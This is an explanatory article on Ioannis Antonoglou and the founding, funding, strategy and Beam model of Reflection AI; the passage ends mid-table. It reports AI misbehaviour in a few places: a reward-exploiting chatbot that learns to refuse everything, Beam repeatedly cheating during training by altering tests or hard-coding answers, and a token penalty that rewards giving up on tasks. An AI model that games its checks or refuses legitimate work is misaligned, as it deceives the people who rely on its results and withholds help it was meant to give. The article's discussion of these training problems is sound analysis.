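# Ioannis Antonoglou, the founding of Reflection AI and its aim of building superintelligence

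## How did Ioannis Antonoglou come to found Reflection AI, and who backed it?

Reflection AI is an artificial intelligence company based in New York. Ioannis Antonoglou and Misha Laskin, researchers at Google DeepMind, founded it in early 2024. Laskin is chief executive, and Antonoglou is president and chief technology officer. They worked out of public view for a year, then in March 2025 announced $130 million of funding and the aim of building "superintelligent autonomous systems", beginning with software that does software engineering by itself. By October 2025 the company had turned to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. It released its first, Beam, in October 2026, according to the newsletter Turing Post (2026).

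Much of the public account of the founding comes from Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that invested early and has since interviewed and profiled both founders. Its pieces are good evidence of what the two men thought, but less reliable on how good the founders are, because Sequoia has money at stake.

### Antonoglou at DeepMind

Antonoglou is Greek. Endeavor Greece, an entrepreneurs' network, has published two conflicting accounts of his education. *From AlphaGo to Autonomous Agents* says he grew up in Thessaloniki and studied at the Aristotle University there. *Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection AI* (2025), which accompanies a podcast interview with him, says he first studied at the National Technical University of Athens. The podcast page is probably more reliable, since he took part in the recording. In both accounts, he then went to the University of Edinburgh. He later did a doctorate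 at University College London, supervised by David Silver, who led AlphaGo.

He joined DeepMind in late 2012, when it was still an independent start-up in London, as its 25th employee and sixth researcher. He told Turing Post in early 2026 that Shane Legg, one of the founders, had recruited him with the words "We're building AGI", and that he had to ask what AGI was. (It stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can think and do things as people can.)

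In those years DeepMind mainly used reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error, making its actions more or less likely according to the reward they earn. Games suited RL because the score supplies the reward. Antonoglou's first collaborator, Volodymyr Mnih, had built DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Mnih asked Antonoglou to turn it into a clean library that other DeepMind researchers could use.

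AlphaGo came next. Go had been hard to program because nobody could write down a rule for scoring a position. A chess program can count pieces, but Go professionals often say only that a position feels right. Antonoglou explained how AlphaGo used two neural networks in place of that feeling in *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, a January 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital. A policy network suggested moves worth considering, and a value network estimated the chance of winning from a position. A search procedure then simulated promising lines of play and used both networks to choose a move. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of human professionals. It then played against itself, and training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The value network learned from these games to predict the winner.

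Antonoglou worked largely on making AlphaGo faster. Early versions ran on 1,200 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, and the system had to answer in real time. In *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, Sequoia's editorial director, Anthony Wing Kosner, describes him writing the low-level code that made the networks fast on graphics chips, then moving the system to Google's first custom AI chips, which were temperamental and hard to use. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul.

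AlphaGo lost the fourth game to Lee, whose 78th move was so unexpected that the program evaluated it as a mistake and continued to rate its own position as ahead. The team then built a benchmark of such blind spots and tried several ways to remove them. Antonoglou said that training a bigger network on more self-played games worked best. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online matches. The experience convinced him that RL at sufficient scale produces systems that are reliable as well as strong, and he soon applied that standard to language models.

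He continued this line of research with AlphaZero, which learned without any human games, and MuZero, which he helped to lead. AlphaZero needed the rules of the game as a perfect simulator, while MuZero learned its own simulator from experience and predicted only what planning requires, such as future rewards and the value of future positions. This meant the method could be applied to problems whose rules nobody can write down, and YouTube has used it for video compression.

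### Gemini, and the decision to leave

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's response ended Antonoglou's game-playing research, and he took charge of a central part of training Gemini, the company's new large language model. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which can then answer questions, write code and use tools. The first stage of training, pre-training, uses very large amounts of data and produces a base model. The later stages, together called post-training, shape how the model behaves and what it does well.

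Antonoglou led the post-training work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge which of a model's answers they prefer, and a reward model learns from those judgements to score new answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that score highly. Antonoglou asked Laskin to lead the work on reward models.

Laskin came to the field indirectly, as he described in Sequoia Capital's 2024 interview *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*. He was born in Russia, moved to Israel at one and to a remote part of Washington State at nine, and took up physics after finding his parents' copy of the Feynman lectures. He finished a doctorate, decided that the great problems of physics belonged to an earlier century, and started a company that predicted inventory for retailers, though he admits he did not care about the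 subject. Kosner writes that the AlphaGo paper abruptly changed Laskin's life, but Laskin describes a more gradual change. AlphaGo caught his attention while he was running the start-up. He then worked through a list of open problems that OpenAI had published, sending its researchers questions until one of them introduced him to Pieter Abbeel, who ran a leading robotics and RL laboratory at Berkeley. In 2021 he joined a DeepMind team in Toronto under Mnih, Antonoglou's old collaborator.

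In the 2024 interview, Laskin set out an observation that drew on both men's experience with Gemini. AlphaGo and Gemini were trained in broadly the same way, first by imitating people and then by improving through RL. Imitation takes a system from nothing to "pretty good", and RL reinforces the good behaviour. Gemini's post-training method was also not specific to chat. Google had collected data on what makes a good conversation and produced a model that conversed well, so the right data for another skill should produce that skill.

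The founders wanted to build agents, by which they meant AI systems that use software to carry out a task over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers. Language models were poor at this, and Laskin explained that they had breadth without depth. Internet text covers an enormous range of tasks, so a model trained on it can attempt almost anything, but very little of that text shows anyone working reliably through a long job. Small errors also compound. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and cannot repair its mistakes, will finish a twenty-step task only about 36 per cent of the time. AlphaGo had the opposite fault. Laskin said that it was perhaps the deepest agent anyone had built, but that it could not play noughts and crosses. In January 2025, Antonoglou also complained that language-model agents were unreliable. He said an amazing demonstration might work one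 time in two, or one in ten, and in the remaining attempts the agent lost its way.

They thought RL could supply the depth, and language models had just made it practical. RL reinforces successes, so it needs a system that sometimes succeeds. By 2024, agents built on language models were completing somewhat more than a tenth of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of real software problems. That rate was too low to be useful to an employer but high enough for RL to start from.

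Defining the reward remained hard. The rules of Go determine who has won, but most work has no such test, and even code that passes its tests can be wrong. A reward model is an imperfect substitute, because the system being trained learns to exploit its mistakes. Laskin gave the example of a chatbot whose training examples show it earning approval for declining sensitive questions, but never for answering one well. The reward model may learn to score every refusal highly, and the chatbot trained with it may then refuse everything. He called this the fundamental problem for agents, and he did not say that he and Antonoglou had solved it.

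Laskin acknowledged that they could have pursued agents at DeepMind, but he left because he wanted to move faster. He thought a "digital AGI", with both breadth and depth, was about three years off, and that the large laboratories were treating depth as a side quest. Antonoglou also spoke of side quests, saying that everyone in a big laboratory works on the main project, while smaller projects get little attention from the leadership and tend to atrophy. They left Google between late February and early March 2024.

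Kosner notes that combining RL with language models was not an obvious direction in early 2024, and that every major laboratory now does it. The founders were therefore right about the method, but their view of their former employer has held up less well, because the big laboratories did not treat the method as marginal for long.

Reflection also differed from most young AI companies, which built products on closed models such as OpenAI's and paid for each use through an API. Those companies could change their instructions to the model but not the model itself. Reflection needed access to the model's parameters, because the kind of RL Antonoglou had in mind changes them. It built its own training system and ran RL on open-weight base models published by other companies. This gave it control over the model at a modest price, as long as others kept publishing good base models.

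Antonoglou has since described the original pitch more broadly, telling Turing Post that investors backed two convictions, that RL would unlock the next set of capabilities and that open models were the future. The documents of the time support only the claim about RL. Reflection AI's launch statement, *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025), discusses RL, language models and coding but not open models, and Turing Post found nothing about openness in Lightspeed's original announcement. Antonoglou may well have told investors in private that open models were the future. Still, as of March 2025 the company had not publicly promised to publish its own models, and training on other people's open models is very different from making that promise.

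### The first $130 million

On 7 March 2025, Reflection disclosed two funding rounds, which later accounts often confuse. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-DeepMind Researchers’ New Startup Aims for Superintelligence* (2025), the venture firms Sequoia Capital and CRV led a $25 million seed round (a start-up's first substantial outside investment). Lightspeed Venture Partners and CRV led the $105 million Series A, the larger round that follows.

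Reflection AI had its seed money well before the announcement. Sequoia Capital dates its partnership with the company to 2024, the year the company was founded, and calls itself the founders' first partner in its launch post, *Partnering with Reflection*. Stephanie Zhan, one of the two Sequoia partners responsible for the investment, also co-hosted the interviews with Laskin and Antonoglou, which helps explain why the interviewers don't press them very hard.

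Lightspeed's website is now less clear about its role in the funding. In August 2026, the firm rewrote its announcement under the title *Open Intelligence for Everyone* (2025) but kept the old date. The new version describes Lightspeed as co-leading the Series A in one paragraph and the whole "$130 million financing" in another. Sacra, which researches private companies, names Sequoia instead of CRV as Lightspeed's co-leader in the Series A. Bloomberg's same-day report is more reliable than either account.

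Bloomberg also named LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, as individual investors. SiliconANGLE's *Superintelligence startup Reflection AI launches with $130M in funding* (2025) added the venture arm of the chipmaker Nvidia, which joined the $2 billion round that October. Sacra also lists SV Angel, Databricks Ventures, Conviction and the investor Lachy Groom, among others. Turing Post puts the company's valuation at about $545 million, a figure Reuters took from the data firm PitchBook, while SiliconANGLE and Verdict report $555 million.

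Either figure is large for a year-old company that had just named its first product area. Bloomberg reported that it had paying customers in financial services and technology, according to PYMNTS's *Reflection AI Raises $130 Million to Build Autonomous Coding Systems*. PYMNTS also cited what the investors wrote that day. Lightspeed called Reflection's system "a leap forward", and CRV imagined engineering teams clearing their backlogs in days instead of months. Sequoia focused on the team, and the investors were surely paying in large part for the founders' records and the people they had hired.

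### Who joined, and who left

The launch statement lists systems that Reflection's staff had worked on before joining, including Antonoglou's game-playing programs, Google's language models PaLM and Gemini, and the chatbots ChatGPT and Character.AI. Aakanksha Chowdhery was the technical lead of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and a lead researcher on Gemini, according to TWIML AI's *Aakanksha Chowdhery*; at Reflection she worked on reinforcement learning for coding agents. Irwan Bello spent six years at Google Brain, joined the founding team of Character.AI, and moved in 2023 to the early ChatGPT team at OpenAI, where he worked on post-training and GPT-4. He joined Reflection's founding team in 2024 and led its post-training.

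Reflection AI grew slowly at first, which Laskin said in 2024 was deliberate. Within its first year it had more than 30 engineers in New York, San Francisco and London, according to Endeavor Greece. In October 2025 Laskin put the team at about 60, mostly researchers and engineers, The American Bazaar reported. Growth sped up after the $2 billion round, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates a staff of 230 to 250 by mid-2026. Lightspeed's August 2026 figure of more than 100 AI researchers recruited since the founding is compatible with that estimate because it counts only researchers.

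The founders have given different reasons at different times for why employees joined. In 2024 Laskin credited Antonoglou's reputation and the chance to learn from him. He compared him to Michael Jordan, whose teammates played better because they tried to match him, and said he had felt this effect himself while working on Gemini. In early 2026 Antonoglou said that people from Gemini, OpenAI, Meta and Apple had joined because of the mission of "building open intelligence". That may be true of later arrivals, but it doesn't easily explain why the first thirty joined, since the company then described itself as building autonomous coders. Both explanations are also the founders' accounts of their employees' motives.

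At least one early recruit, Bello, has left. According to his own timeline, his time at Reflection ended in 2026. He writes that he is starting something new in AI and science, but gives no reason for leaving. His departure is notable because he led post-training, which was the founders' speciality and the part of the work on which they had staked the company.

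## What did the company mean by superintelligence, and why did it start with coding?

In its launch statement of 7 March 2025, Reflection AI defined superintelligence as "an autonomous system that will do most cognitive work on a computer". Such a system would also find better ways of working that people had not considered. The company's example was move 37 from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like an error at first and turned out to be brilliant. The company planned to build a superintelligent coding system first, then use the same blueprint for every other kind of computer work.

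This goal is narrower than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Writers on AI risk usually mean a system far more capable than the best humans in practically every field, including science, strategy and persuasion. "Most cognitive work on a computer" describes the range of work the system can do, so a system as capable as a competent office worker could meet that part of the definition. Only the part about discovering better methods requires the system to outdo people.

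Antonoglou's later definition of AGI leaves out even that. In early 2026 Turing Post asked him to define AGI and superintelligence, and he gave a single answer, describing an agent that can do what a person can with the software on a computer. He compared it to a productivity tool. He thought building it would take better engineering and better combinations of existing methods, but no major scientific breakthrough, though he allowed that AGI as other people define it might require one.

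### The learning loop from AlphaZero

Imitating people can bring a system to roughly their level, but it won't produce a move like AlphaGo's move 37. For that, Antonoglou looks to the loop that trained AlphaZero, which he explained in his Sequoia Capital interview. AlphaZero kept AlphaGo's policy network and value network. Adding a search made the policy play better than it did alone. The search tried promising continuations and used the value network to judge the resulting positions. Training then taught the policy to imitate this better play and the value network to predict the winner. Searching with the improved policy produced still better play, and the cycle repeated.

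Antonoglou calls the search a "policy improvement operator", meaning a procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one. With such a procedure, he said, developers can "effectively exchange compute for intelligence". They also no longer depend on human examples, which he expected language-model developers to run short of within a year or two. He acknowledged that models get worse if they simply train on their own output. The training therefore needs a way to pick out the output that is better than usual.

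For code, tests can show which attempts succeeded. If a model makes eight separate attempts to fix a bug and two pass the tests, training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. In a common version of the method, a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. The weights set how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from each attempt. If three attempts in eight pass next time, the model has improved, and training continues from there.

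Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used eight attempts per task in this way in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They explain that when all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing. This happens in 43 per cent of groups on a task that the model solves one time in ten, and in 66 per cent on a task it solves one time in twenty. The researchers therefore gave partial credit. An attempt that met 3 of 12 new requirements scored 0.25, but an attempt that met all 12 and broke something that had worked before scored zero.

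The comparison with AlphaZero is loose. In Go, the opponent improves along with the player, so self-play keeps producing suitable games, and the rules decide every result. In software, somebody has to supply the problems and the tests. Experts wrote all 1,700 training tasks that Mehta and colleagues used. Eight independent attempts are also a crude search, because no value network guides an attempt while it is under way.

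### Reliability over many steps

Agents that only "sometimes" succeed bothered Antonoglou so much because small errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job, it finishes *n* steps with probability *p* to the power *n*.

| Success at each step | Finishes 20 steps | Finishes 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 82% | 22% |
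| 99.9% | 98% | 86% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 95 to 99 per cent more than doubles the success rate on a twenty-step job. Real jobs are often longer. On DeepSWE, a benchmark in which models add new features to existing software, the untrained model in Mehta and colleagues' experiment took a median of 150 steps.

The formula underestimates the reliability of agents that notice their mistakes, and Antonoglou thought teaching agents to do this was the best way to make them reliable. An agent that gets 95 per cent of steps right and repairs half its errors effectively gets 97.5 per cent right, which raises its chance of finishing twenty steps from 36 to 60 per cent.

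The 2026 experiment supports him on this point. The median failed run on DeepSWE passed 86 per cent of its target tests, so the untrained model was usually close. After RL, its success rate rose from 31.0 to 43.4 per cent, and the median run shortened from 150 steps to 98. On tasks that only the trained model solved, the researchers saw it check its work against the full list of requirements, whereas the untrained model had tested only the cases its code already handled.

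### Does skill at coding carry over to other work?

In 2024, the company planned to begin with constrained settings such as web browsing, coding and operating systems, and to widen out from there, according to Sequoia Capital's summary of its interview with Laskin. By March 2025, coding came first. Code could be checked with tests, and the work took place entirely on computers, which Antonoglou considered a messy but contained environment. There were also buyers for it. Sequoia Capital's launch article described agents that would start with narrow, tedious jobs, such as refactoring old code or finding security holes, and take on more as they improved.

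In its launch statement, the company went further, claiming that once a system could plan, write and refine complex software, similar capabilities would "seamlessly transfer" to other computer work. This conflates two ideas. The training method may work elsewhere, given suitable rewards, or the skill itself may carry over, so that a model trained on code gets better at, say, preparing a budget without having practised it.

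The difference matters because much office work has no equivalent of a test suite. No program can decide whether a memo is persuasive or a hiring recommendation is sound. That is a modest problem if the skill carries over, but if only the method does, Reflection has to find a trustworthy reward for each new kind of work.

The founders offered two answers. One was to use a reward model or ask the language model to judge its own output, but Laskin worried that systems would learn to exploit a flawed judge. The other was to develop the company's systems alongside users and measure them on real work. That is a sensible way to discover that a reward model has gone wrong, but it can't easily replace one. Even the small training run by Mehta and colleagues needed more than 13,000 graded attempts, and few customers would grade that many.

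The evidence on transfer is mixed, and not much of it bears directly on Reflection's plan. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) examined models trained with RL on different subjects. Those trained on code improved by an average of 9.5 per cent on code and 15.4 per cent on mathematics. But models trained on code, mathematics or both did not improve on tasks that rely on broad knowledge and looser reasoning, where the average change was −0.27 per cent. Training on those knowledge-heavy tasks did help with mathematics and code.

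*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found the same direction of transfer in agents. The researchers trained an open-weight model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, none of which involved software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult software problems, rose by 5.8 percentage points. The trained model was better at keeping track of the overall goal and checking its results, and the share of its coding runs that included a formal test nearly doubled. The researchers suggest that long tasks in any field teach these habits, though they call the causal link a hypothesis.

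Each of those office tasks came with a program that checked the finished files and services against several criteria. So developers can build automatically checked rewards for office work, at least where the result is a correct spreadsheet or a properly scheduled meeting.

Mehta and colleagues trained a model on code alone and found gains on all six outside benchmarks. On one, made up of builds lasting several hours, the model went from solving 1 of 20 tasks to solving 5. They conclude that the model had learned a way of finishing work rather than new knowledge. That is encouraging for Reflection's theory, but all six benchmarks test coding or command-line work. Both 2026 experiments also come from Surge AI, which sells training data and so benefits from the finding that a small set of expert-written tasks can improve a model substantially.

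On balance, the evidence favours the blueprint over seamless transfer. Agents seem to pick up general working habits from long tasks with checkable results. But the clearest transfer between fields is from other fields to coding, which would justify starting with varied office work about as well as starting with code.

### His forecasts

In the interview that Sequoia Capital released on 28 January 2025, Antonoglou said he expected agents to pass 50 per cent on SWE-bench in one to three years and reach 90 per cent in three to five. He may have recorded it some months earlier, since he counts about 12 years from 2012 and names GPT-4 as the latest big advance.

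Neither he nor his interviewers said which version of SWE-bench they meant. The original has 2,294 problems taken from 12 open-source Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that software engineers checked, and most developers report scores on it.

On Verified, the 50 per cent forecast was out of date before the interview appeared. Neubig and Wang (2024) announced a score of 53 per cent in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* on 1 November 2024. His forecast was more accurate for the original version, on which the software company Sonar (2026) announced 52.62 per cent, the top score at the time. The announcement came on 19 February 2026, close to the early end of his date range.

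At least on Verified, a model passed 90 per cent much sooner than he expected. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which *SWE-bench*, a reference page on the benchmark, lists at 93.9 per cent. That was a little over 14 months after the interview came out, and he had forecast at least three years.

By then the benchmark had lost much of its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI, which had created Verified, stopped reporting scores on it on 23 February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its reviewers examined 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and judged 59.4 per cent of them seriously flawed. In one case the tests called a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct fixes failed. OpenAI also found that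 leading models from three companies, including OpenAI, could reproduce some of the published fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have passed some of these by remembering the published fixes. But memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the model's progress, because OpenAI found much less of it on SWE-Bench Pro, where Mythos Preview scored 77.8 per cent, up from 53.4 per cent for Anthropic's previous model. OpenAI later estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken. Even allowing for the flawed problems, Antonoglou was too cautious about the speed of progress.

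His remaining forecast is harder to assess. He said that language models had their "AlphaGo moment" with ChatGPT, and that within five years (by January 2030) they would have an "AlphaZero moment", when more computing power directly yields more intelligence without human intervention.

For code, the closest published attempt among these experiments is *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), in which a single model plants bugs in real software and learns to repair them. Its failed repairs become new, harder bugs, so the problems get harder as it improves, as a Go opponent does in self-play. This worked better than training only on bugs left over from earlier rounds. But when the researchers simply asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes that taught it little, so they had to steer it towards removing larger pieces of code and drawing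 on each project's history. The method removes much of the human work from training, but it still starts from software that people wrote.

### Asimov

Reflection introduced its first product, Asimov, on 16 July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI’s autonomous coding agent Asimov learns from more than just code* (2025). Asimov answered engineers' questions about large, complicated codebases, and was more modest than the autonomous coders the company had described four months earlier. Reflection argued in *Introducing Asimov* that engineering teams spend up to 70 per cent of their time understanding and designing code and only about 10 per cent writing it. It also argued that an agent has to understand software before it can write it at a superintelligent level.

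Asimov read design documents, GitHub discussions, emails and chat messages as well as code, because these are often the only record of why engineers made a technical decision. Several small agents, called retrievers, searched this material for relevant passages, and a larger reasoning model, called the combiner, used what they found to write an answer. Engineers could also tell Asimov to remember a fact about their system for the whole team, and their company could control who could edit those memories.

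Reflection ran a blind comparison with maintainers of some of the largest open-source projects and reported that they preferred Asimov's answers to those of other coding products 60 to 80 per cent of the time. Maintainers are good judges of answers about their own code, and hiding the product names removes an obvious bias. However, Reflection didn't name the rival products in its launch post or give the number of maintainers and questions, and people can prefer a wrong answer. There is also no test suite for explanations of code, so the company's first product fell outside the area where its argument for coding was strongest.

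Asimov also did little to test the founders' training method. The version Reflection launched ran on other companies' models, according to *RL for Autonomous Coding*, AI Engineer's conference page for a talk by Aakanksha Chowdhery.

Reflection offered early access through a waitlist. When Turing Post tried to join in March 2026, the link led to a company blog post from the previous October. Antonoglou still maintained that coding agents' main limitation was that they didn't know what a team's engineers know, the problem Asimov addressed. But by then the company had assigned everyone to build a general model of its own, and he said applications would have to wait.

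## Why did the company turn to open models, and what has it released?

Antonoglou says Reflection ran out of good open base models to build on, and a weak one limits what RL can achieve. Meta's Llama 3 had been strong, but he was disappointed by Llama 4, which came out in April 2025, a month after Reflection's launch. He told Turing Post in early 2026 that the West then had no open base model good enough for RL at scale, and that only Reflection was in a position to build one. The company therefore decided to do its own pre-training, which also let it choose the data with the later RL in mind.

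Llama 4 explains only part of the decision. The best open models were by then Chinese, and Reflection could have run RL on one of those, such as DeepSeek's. Antonoglou spoke well of the Chinese laboratories and cited them as proof that a company can publish its models and still make money. So his argument also depends on a Chinese base model being unsuitable. He came close to explaining why when he said that Reflection needed a model it could deploy safely, and that the West ought to have a general open model of its own, but he didn't say what was wrong with the Chinese ones. The reason was probably commercial, since the governments and large companies that Reflection wanted as customers might well refuse to use Chinese models.

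He also overstated how alone Reflection was. Turing Post pointed out that OpenAI published open-weight reasoning models in August 2025, that the research institute Ai2 released two generations of its fully open OLMo models that year, and that Nvidia had a family of open models, Nemotron 3.

By early 2026, the product had also changed from an autonomous coder to what Antonoglou called a "general agent model," though coding was still a large part of it.

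### Was openness in the original pitch?

Nothing in the launch statement supports Antonoglou's claim, in his Turing Post interview, that investors backed openness from the start. The claim also fits poorly with his account of the change of course. He said in the same interview that in the early days "we just wanted to focus on" reinforcement learning.

The two statements can be reconciled. He said that Llama 3 had already shown people the value of open models, and that such models give customers complete control over their AI. A founder could have made that case to investors in 2024 while planning only to build on other companies' open models. No pitch document is public to show what he told them. The company's public message had changed by October 2025, when it promised "frontier open intelligence accessible to all" in its funding announcement.

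### Money and chips

Pre-training a large model costs far more than improving an existing one. On 9 October 2025 Reflection announced a $2 billion funding round that valued it at $8 billion, including the new money. That was almost 15 times the roughly $545 million valuation reported in March. Antonoglou said the company raised the money to pay for computing power.

Reflection raised another round in 2026, reportedly $2.5 billion led by JPMorgan, according to Turing Post. Turing Post dates the round to April, while FutureSearch dates it to March. On 23 April, Laskin confirmed a valuation of $25 billion before the new investment. The valuation had tripled in about six months, during which Reflection released no model.

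Reflection then signed two large contracts for computing power. On 22 June 2026 it agreed to rent Nvidia GB300 systems at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre for up to $6.3 billion through 2029. FutureSearch puts the rent at about $150 million a month, which adds up to the $6.3 billion maximum over 42 months. On 14 July Reflection signed a deal worth more than $1 billion with the cloud company Nebius.

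Together the contracts could cost over $7 billion, while the company's disclosed funding rounds add up to about $4.6 billion. Reflection doesn't have to cover the difference at once. After the first three months, either side can end the SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice, so Reflection could leave if money runs short, but SpaceX could also take the chips back.

### Who is supposed to pay

Reflection plans to make money from large companies that build on its models and from governments that want sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state or organisation runs and controls on infrastructure it chooses. A customer that rents a closed model sends its data to the supplier and has to accept any changes the supplier makes. If the customer has the weights, it can run the model on its own machines, adapt it and keep it. *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin,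 2026) quotes Laskin's argument for open models: "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open."

Customers can own an open model without paying the company that made it, and other firms can host it and charge for access. So Reflection has to sell something related to the model, such as help with adapting and running it.

Antonoglou argued that open models have lagged behind closed ones because their makers had no "commercial engine", and that the Chinese laboratories have now found one. Turing Post replied that those laboratories have advantages Reflection lacks, including large domestic platforms, stronger government support and access to stock-market listings. It also collected estimates of the market, which vary widely depending on how the market is defined. Gartner expects spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure to reach $80 billion in 2026, and McKinsey suggests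 that sovereignty requirements could shape $500 billion to $600 billion of AI spending by 2030. Most of that money will probably go first to data centres and cloud services, so neither figure is a good guide to what a model developer can earn.

### The criticism of March 2026

Ksenia Se interviewed Antonoglou for the newsletter Turing Post and came away more sceptical than she had expected. On 8 March 2026, the newsletter published a long critical analysis. Reflection had raised more than $2 billion and spoke of open science, but it had no public model. Its page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, was empty, its blog had two posts, and Asimov was still not generally available.

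The analysis also questioned the strategy. A company selling a coding agent can earn revenue and learn from customers while its models improve. Reflection had given that up to compete on base models, where its rivals had more chips, more data and more practice. Turing Post called this "the slowest possible road in the fastest market". Se asked Antonoglou when Reflection would release something, and he told her she would have to wait.

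Reflection previewed its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October. The release missed the company's early-2026 targets but came sooner than FutureSearch had expected. Shortly beforehand, FutureSearch's median forecast was late January 2027, and it gave a 10 per cent chance of a release by 15 October.

Turing Post has since updated its article to acknowledge that Reflection has shipped a model, but says the release doesn't settle whether the company can beat its rivals or build a lasting business. Antonoglou told Se that adoption is "the only metric that truly matters". Beam is too new to judge by adoption, but its design and test results are public.

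### How Reflection built Beam

Beam is a text-only model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which it uses 23.4 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word). Most of its 52 layers have 256 small networks each, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces the computation needed to run the model, but the computer still has to hold all the parameters in memory. Beam can take in up to a million tokens at once.

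According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pre-training took just under four weeks on 6,144 GB300 chips and used 23.8 trillion tokens. Code and English-language web text each made up 35 per cent of the tokens, and scientific and mathematical text another 24 per cent. Reflection emphasised code, science and mathematics to prepare the model for reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

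Antonoglou seems to have been right that Reflection could give RL a better start by building its own base model. Before any RL, Beam's base model solved 49.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a Chinese base model with twice as many parameters, has a reported score of 35.7 per cent under a different test setup. On a 2026 mathematics competition, Beam's base model scored 63.7 per cent and MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 11.5 per cent. Part of this lead probably comes from an intermediate training stage rich in worked problems from mathematics and programming, but a developer can add such a stage more easily when it controls the whole training process.

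The main RL run then lasted four weeks on about 10,500 GB300 chips. The model made more than 100 million attempts at nearly a million tasks, an average of about a hundred per task. Reflection believes this is one of the largest RL runs by any open laboratory. For comparison, the small coding experiment by Mehta and colleagues used about 13,000 attempts.

Long tasks made the training run hard to organise. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, but in one training step out of five, at least one attempt had lasted more than six hours. Waiting for the slowest attempt would have left expensive chips idle, so Reflection kept updating the model while attempts were still in progress. A long attempt could therefore begin with one version of the model and end with a later one. This dealt with the waiting but did not solve what Antonoglou had called the most important question in RL, which is how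 an agent that takes a great many steps can learn which of them mattered.

Reflection also had to deal with flawed rewards, which Laskin had called the fundamental problem for agents. On software tasks, a separate model checked each solution that passed the tests for cheating, such as altered tests or hard-coded answers, and Reflection treated any it caught as a failure. The staff kept revising the checking model's instructions during the run because the model being trained kept cheating in new ways.

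One result bears on the launch statement's claim that skill at coding would transfer to other computer work. Reflection did not train the model on web-search tasks until 83 per cent of the way through the run. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, still rose from 50.1 to 57.9 per cent between the 27 and 83 per cent marks. This transfer was real but modest, and the training in that period included mathematics and science as well as code.

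### The penalty on tokens

Reflection's main selling point for Beam is that it finishes tasks with fewer tokens. Customers usually pay by the token, so a model that uses fewer can be cheaper even at a higher price per token. Reflection encouraged brevity by lowering the model's reward with each token it produced.

Antonoglou told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that if a team applies the penalty naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task".

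An invented example shows why. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point, and each attempt loses 0.2 points for the tokens it uses, whether it succeeds or not. A model that solves 10 per cent of its tasks averages 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 points per attempt. It does better by giving up immediately, which uses almost no tokens and scores about zero. A model that solves 80 per cent averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, so it does better by trying. The model breaks even at a success rate of 20 per cent.

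The result depends on the fact that Reflection penalized failed attempts for the tokens they used. If it had penalized only successful attempts, even the weaker model would have averaged 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 points, and trying would always have been better than giving up.

Scoring attempts in groups adds to the problem. When every attempt in a group fails, they normally all get the same score and the model learns nothing. With a token penalty, the shortest failure gets the best score, so training pushes the model to fail in fewer tokens.

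Antonoglou's remedy was a very large amount of RL, which raises the success rate until trying is more worthwhile than giving up. Reflection also removed the tasks that the model almost never solved, which must have helped because giving up is most advantageous on those tasks.

When asked what Beam had lost by being brief, Antonoglou answered, "You don't give up anything." Reflection's figures partly support him. Later versions of Beam matched the scores of earlier ones on the software benchmark DeepSWE while using fewer tokens. But these versions all came from a single training run. To find out how much the penalty reduced performance, if at all, Reflection would have to compare Beam with a model trained the same way without it.

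### How good is it?

The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam with other open-weight models. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra are American, and the other three rivals shown here are Chinese. The scores are percentages.

| | Beam | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 501 | 975 | 550 | 744 | 2,800 | 748 |
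| Active per token (billions) | 23 | 41 | 55 | 40 | 104 | 16 |
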